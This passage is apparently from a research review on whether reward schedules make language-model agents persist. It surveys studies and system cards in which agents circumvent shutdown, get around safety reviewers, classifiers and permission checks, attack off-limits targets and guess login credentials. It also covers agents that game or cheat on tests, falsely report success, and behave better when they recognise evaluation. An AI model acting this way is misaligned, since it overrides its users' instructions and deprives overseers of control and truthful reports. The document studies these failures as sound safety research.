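But the comparison model in the fine-tuning test had received no reinforcement learning. (Khursheed and colleagues describe the two models as matched for computing power, but that was true only in the test with instructions.) Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary reinforcement learning might have produced the same resistance. Their result is consistent with reward making some behaviors harder to remove, but they did not vary how reliably they gave the reward.

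### Turning these experiments into tests of intermittent reward

Most of these experiments already contain a way to change a behavior and measure how much of it remains. They lack two groups of models that learned the behavior under different schedules:

| Experiment | What researchers would have to add |
|---|---|
| Schulz | Reward the correct sequence either every time or half the time, and never reward wrong ones. Then reward the reversed sequence in the same game. |
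| *Unrewarded Exploration* | Add a group with unreliable reward, then change which answers earn reward in every group. |
| Souly and colleagues | Teach the switch to German with reward instead of examples, paying for it every time or half the time, before the clean training. |
| Ji and colleagues; Bach and colleagues | Teach safe answers with reliable or unreliable reward, then fine-tune both groups on the same examples. |
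| Wu and Tang | Reward successful cheating every time or half the time until both groups cheat equally often. Then make the tests impossible to rewrite and count the steps until the attempts stop. |
| *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* | Withhold reward from a random half of correct answers while the shortcut forms, then apply the same penalty to both groups. |
| Khursheed and colleagues | Pass on the judge's reward for all answers that follow the constitution, or for a random half, before rewarding the opposite behavior. |
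| Jagadeesh and colleagues | Reward beneficial behavior every time or half the time, with equal amounts of reinforcement learning, before the harmful fine-tuning. |

Researchers would also have to choose how to withhold the reward. A noisy verifier sometimes gives a correct answer a score of zero. If other answers in the same GRPO group are rewarded, the update then makes that correct answer less likely. A cap like Wu and Tang's leaves the surplus answers out of the update, so they aren't penalized. Both methods make reinforcement intermittent, but only a score of zero resembles the empty food tray in animal experiments. Testing the explanations that depend on remembering failure would require showing the model its score before the next attempt.

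Schulz's result is another reason to teach both groups an unrelated task as well, since models trained with unreliable reward may be slower to learn anything new.

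## Observations of deployed language-model agents

Language-model agents sometimes keep working on a task after repeated failures, after clear evidence that it is impossible, or after someone has told them to stop. Developers and outside evaluators documented many such cases in 2025 and 2026. All of them concern persistence within an episode, not resistance to retraining.

### Tasks that cannot be completed

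Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, turned ordinary tasks into impossible ones. They had several models complete each task, identified the tools that every successful run had used, and removed those tools. A payment task, for example, might lose the only tool that can make payments. The researchers checked 283 of the 1,036 altered tasks and confirmed that over 94% of those were impossible. They then told nine models to judge, before starting, whether each task was feasible, and to reply with a stop signal if it wasn't.

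GPT-5.5 wrongly went ahead on 23.5% of the impossible tasks, the lowest rate, and Qwen3.5-9B on 73.9%, the highest. The models did worst on customer-service tasks with long chains of dependent steps, where seven of the nine went ahead at least 67% of the time. Splitting the work between an agent that plans and an agent that acts cut the average rate from 54.6% to 17.5%. (An agent that refused every task would score perfectly on this measure, so it means little without the success rate on the original tasks. GPT-5.5 completed 51.1% of those, somewhat fewer than most of the others.)

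None of these models had failed at anything when they decided to go ahead, so the test measures whether a model recognizes an impossible task more than whether it gives up on one. But agents can also continue when they have evidence that a task is impossible. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) describes agents that could have reported that a task was infeasible, but instead invented missing buttons, skipped the impossible steps or reported success too early. An agent that falsely reports success has stopped working, so measuring only how long agents work would miss this behavior.

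Some agents have the opposite problem and stall during long tasks. *OptionWorld* (2026) documents this in assistants given errands that last several days, such as sorting out a disputed insurance payment. In one case, an agent saved a mistaken interpretation in its memory, which later led it to do nothing. Training has therefore not made agents persistent in every situation.

### Warnings and restrictions

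The most detailed rates come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks. This one compares GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Behavior | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Looked for a way around a warning or access error | 64% | 19% |
| Tried to get around a safety reviewer's denial | 5% | 0% |
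| Attacked an off-limits shortcut during a near-impossible security task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Received a serious misconduct flag in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

The first two tests begin just after the agent meets the obstacle, so they measure its reaction to one refusal rather than to a long series of failures. In most of its failures on the second test, Sol issued a command much like the one the reviewer had blocked. For the third test, OpenAI chose the hardest problems in a security benchmark and planted an easier target that the agent had no permission to attack. Sol and Astra took all three tests at maximum reasoning effort, without the safeguards that OpenAI adds to its products.

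The last row is closer to ordinary use. OpenAI reran 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks in a simulation, and an automated monitor flagged actions that a user would strongly object to. Not all of these actions involved persistence, but OpenAI attributes misconduct in coding generally to overeagerness to finish the task and permissive readings of instructions.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a lower figure for Sol on the test with the off-limits target, 48%, and the same 0% for Astra. The online post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* questions whether that 0% reflects better behavior, because a model that recognizes a test may behave well only during the test. In the simulated coding tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed such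 awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This partly answers the objection, though a model might recognize a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

An earlier case links persistence more directly to training. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a model designed to work alone for very long periods often kept trying when it met a restriction, whereas previous models usually stopped and returned to the user. It once spent an hour finding a way past a restriction to publish a result outside the company, against its instructions. OpenAI paused access to the model and restored it after further training and closer monitoring. OpenAI gives no rates and doesn't identify which part of the original training made the model more persistent.

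Two other reports give similar evidence. Palisade Research's *Shutdown resistance* reports that some OpenAI reasoning models circumvented shutdown mechanisms to finish a task, even when explicitly told to allow shutdown. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, describes the model working around safety classifiers and broken permission checks. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and the model did it to complete the user's task rather than to pursue a goal of its own. This rate can't be compared with OpenAI's because the two companies counted different things in different settings.

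### Training that never rewards stopping

*Simulated Users & Sad AIs* tries to explain such behavior by pointing to training environments that never reward a stuck model for reporting that it is stuck. Adding tasks that do reward this, such as a request to edit a file that doesn't exist, may not fix the problem for long tasks if the added tasks are all short. The model can then learn that reporting a problem is rewarded early on but never after long work. Even a model that initially reported failure late in a task would lose the habit, because it would get no reward for doing so.

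The GRPO update rule narrows this claim. It makes reporting failure less likely only when another attempt in the group succeeds, because a group in which every attempt fails changes nothing. Training therefore discourages stopping on hard but solvable tasks, and the model then carries the habit of continuing over to impossible ones.

The essay adds that environments come from many suppliers, who may disagree about when a model should ask for help, refuse or hand back partial work. With no consistent rule to learn, a model may fall back on continuing with the task, the one behavior every environment rewards. If different people's work resembles different environments, this might also explain why some constantly meet agents that cheat and others almost never do. The author calls these guesses speculative and admits having no direct evidence that the simulated users are inconsistent. Cheng and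 colleagues note that existing agent benchmarks mainly reward persistent execution, but this is weak indirect support because developers don't necessarily train on those benchmarks.

### Training at the edge of competence

The essay's second argument starts from the difficulty of training tasks. Models learn most from problems that they will probably fail in a single attempt but probably solve at least once in 64. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, 64 attempts have a 96% chance of including a success, but about 61 of them will earn no reward. The essay concludes that models spend most of their training failing, and that many of their successes come only after a long struggle.

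The model makes each of the 64 attempts without seeing the others, so a low success rate does not by itself teach it that failure comes before reward. It can learn that only from failures within an attempt, as when a program fails its tests several times before the model fixes it.

Hard tasks do favor attempts that continue through such failures. Suppose that each try at fixing a program works 5% of the time. An attempt that allows 10 tries succeeds 40% of the time, and one that allows 50 succeeds 92% of the time. If each try works half the time, both succeed at least 99.9% of the time, and there is almost nothing to gain from the extra 40. Training on the harder program would therefore reward persistence much more strongly. (This assumes that tries are independent and cost nothing, and nobody has tested it on a real training run.)

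The calculation also assumes a perfect grader. So if the argument is right, it explains why agents are persistent, but it doesn't show that rewarding the same correct answer intermittently has any effect.

### Representations of desperation

The essay suggests, based on two experiments, that this struggle also strengthens something like desperation, which then leads to reward hacking. In reward hacking, the model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored instead of doing the work.

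In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories, then subtracted the average across emotions to find a pattern characteristic of each one. They could measure how strongly a pattern was present during other tasks, or add it artificially, which is called steering. They stress that these patterns do not imply that the model feels anything.

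A summary of Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes coding tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. The "desperate" pattern was weak during the first attempt, rose after each failure, spiked when the model considered cheating, and subsided once a cheating solution passed. Steering the model toward desperation increased cheating, and steering it toward calm reduced it. Some of the extra cheating came with composed, methodical reasoning, so the model's output would not always reveal the pattern.

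The essay reports this finding accurately, but the finding supports only part of its argument. The researchers studied a finished model, so they did not show that successful training attempts strengthen the desperate pattern. The patterns mostly reflect whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, and the researchers found no lasting emotional state in the model's activity. They also trace the patterns to the human writing in pretraining. Later training of Sonnet 4.5 made gloomy and reflective patterns more active and some intense ones, such as exasperation, less active. The coding experiment measured cheating, which can end a task quickly, rather than how long the model kept working.

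### Hacking learned from filtered data

The second experiment is meant to show how a tendency to cheat could spread even when training never rewards cheating. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems that each included one incorrect test. A prompt encouraged the model to pass the tests even if it had to write a special case for the wrong one, and it wrote one 28% of the time. The researchers removed these answers and fine-tuned the model on the honest ones, without the encouraging prompt. The model then cheated more often than it had originally.

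The likely reason is that the honest answers still contained traces of the prompt. Half of the accompanying reasoning mentioned the test cases, and 32% stated an intention to pass the tests. When a reader suggested that some cheating answers had slipped through the filter, the reply in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* was that there were only 146 examples, and that a manual check of many of them had found and removed two or three such answers.

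The effect depended on the change of prompt. When the researchers kept the encouraging prompt during training, the same kind of honest data made the model cheat less. Reinforcement learning normally uses the same prompt to generate an attempt and to learn from it, so it resembles this comparison more than the main experiment. The researchers also used supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. In GPT-4.1, which already cheated often, even training with the changed prompt reduced cheating, though by less than ordinary training did. In the post, the researchers conclude that this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat. The experiment still shows that reasoning can affect later behavior even if the final answers are all honest, which the essay's argument requires.

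One reader of the essay objected that an intelligent agent should try unusual ideas when the usual ones fail. On that view, the fault lies in which ideas the model is willing to try. Another reader replied that unusual methods are justified only for problems important enough to need them, and that it is often better to ask the user. The objection matters for measurement because a long run of legitimate attempts and a quick break-in can both count as "not giving up".

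### Rival explanations

Several causes could produce an agent that doesn't stop. They predict different things about when it will:

| Possible cause | Pattern that would favor it |
|---|---|
| In training, success often followed visible failures | The agent continues longest after the kinds of failure that used to come before success, even on new tasks |
| Training never rewarded stopping | The agent stops in situations where training rewarded it, such as a missing file at the start, but not late in a long task |
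| Trying cost nothing in training | The agent repeats cheap, hopeless actions, and does so less after training with a charge for each try |
| The model imitates people in its training text | The behavior is present before reinforcement learning and changes with the character the model is playing |
| The prompt asks for persistence | The behavior changes with the instructions while the weights stay the same |
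| Training rewarded the workaround itself | The agent uses the particular workaround that earned reward |
| The model loses track of its instructions | Violations increase with the length of the run, and reminders prevent them |

The first cause resembles frustration theory without the emotion. It does not easily explain the behavior of the agents that Cheng and colleagues tested, because they went ahead before anything had failed. A lack of reward for stopping would explain this better, but so would not noticing that the tool was missing.

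Instructions clearly affect how agents behave. In another of OpenAI's tests, agents used simulated workplace software with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. Giving Sol a policy on when to ask for the user's approval cut its rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%. However, Astra's rate was only 3.4% without the policy, so most of the difference between the models must come from something else.

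Models could first learn the behavior that later training strengthens by imitating people, and the human origin of the desperate pattern is some evidence for this. But imitation can't easily explain why OpenAI's long-running model kept trying where earlier models stopped, since all of them had learned from human text.

For that model, OpenAI found that poor memory for instructions was part of the problem, and that training it to remember them kept its behavior acceptable for longer. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the commentator thezvi doubts that forgetting was the main cause, and argues that training the model not to give up also taught it to keep trying to get past its restrictions. A separate incident in OpenAI's account favors this view, since the model stated in its reasoning that it was acting to get around a security check, which it therefore had not forgotten.

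Training can also reward a workaround by accident. Anthropic found that some environments for training Claude Mythos 5.1 to operate a computer had rewarded it for guessing login credentials, and that the habit had spread to other environments. Someone who saw only the finished model might mistake repeated guessing at a login screen for general persistence or the effect of an unreliable reward. Anthropic could trace the guessing to a specific mistake because it had the training records.

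Sometimes an agent keeps running because of the program around the model, not the model itself. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) searched 6,549 agent projects for endless loops and confirmed 68 in 47 of them. In one case, the program kept calling the model for a plan until it returned one the program could parse, and would have done so however the model had been trained.

### What developers disclose about training

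Observers outside the labs can't test whether the reward schedule caused an agent's behavior because they don't know what the schedule was. The GPT-6 Astra system card describes the model's reinforcement learning in a few sentences, explaining that such models learn to try different strategies and recognize mistakes. Anthropic's description of its training process lists the types of data and the aims of later training. Neither includes the success rates on training tasks, how often graders rejected correct work, or how often an honest report of failure earned a reward.

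The agents' behavior doesn't show how they were rewarded in training. Suppose one model was trained on hard tasks with a perfect grader and no reward for stopping, while another was trained on easier tasks with a grader that rejected half of its correct answers. Both might retry a broken tool 30 times. The transcripts wouldn't show the grader's mistakes either.

Comparing successive models doesn't isolate the effect of the reward schedule, because developers change many things at once. OpenAI's changes between Sol and Astra ranged from the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning, and Astra's training penalized cheating and unauthorized actions. Any of these could have reduced the unwanted persistence.

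*Simulated Users & Sad AIs* predicts that four to ten people could probably find the cause of the misbehavior in a month or two if they had an unbiased sample of 10% or 20% of a laboratory's training environments. The sample would show whether stopping ever earned reward and which workarounds did. It would be less useful for judging the effect of unreliable reward, because the tasks with the least reliable graders may also be the longest and hardest. To separate the effect of reliability from the effects of length and difficulty, the laboratory would have to retrain the model and change only the reliability of the reward.
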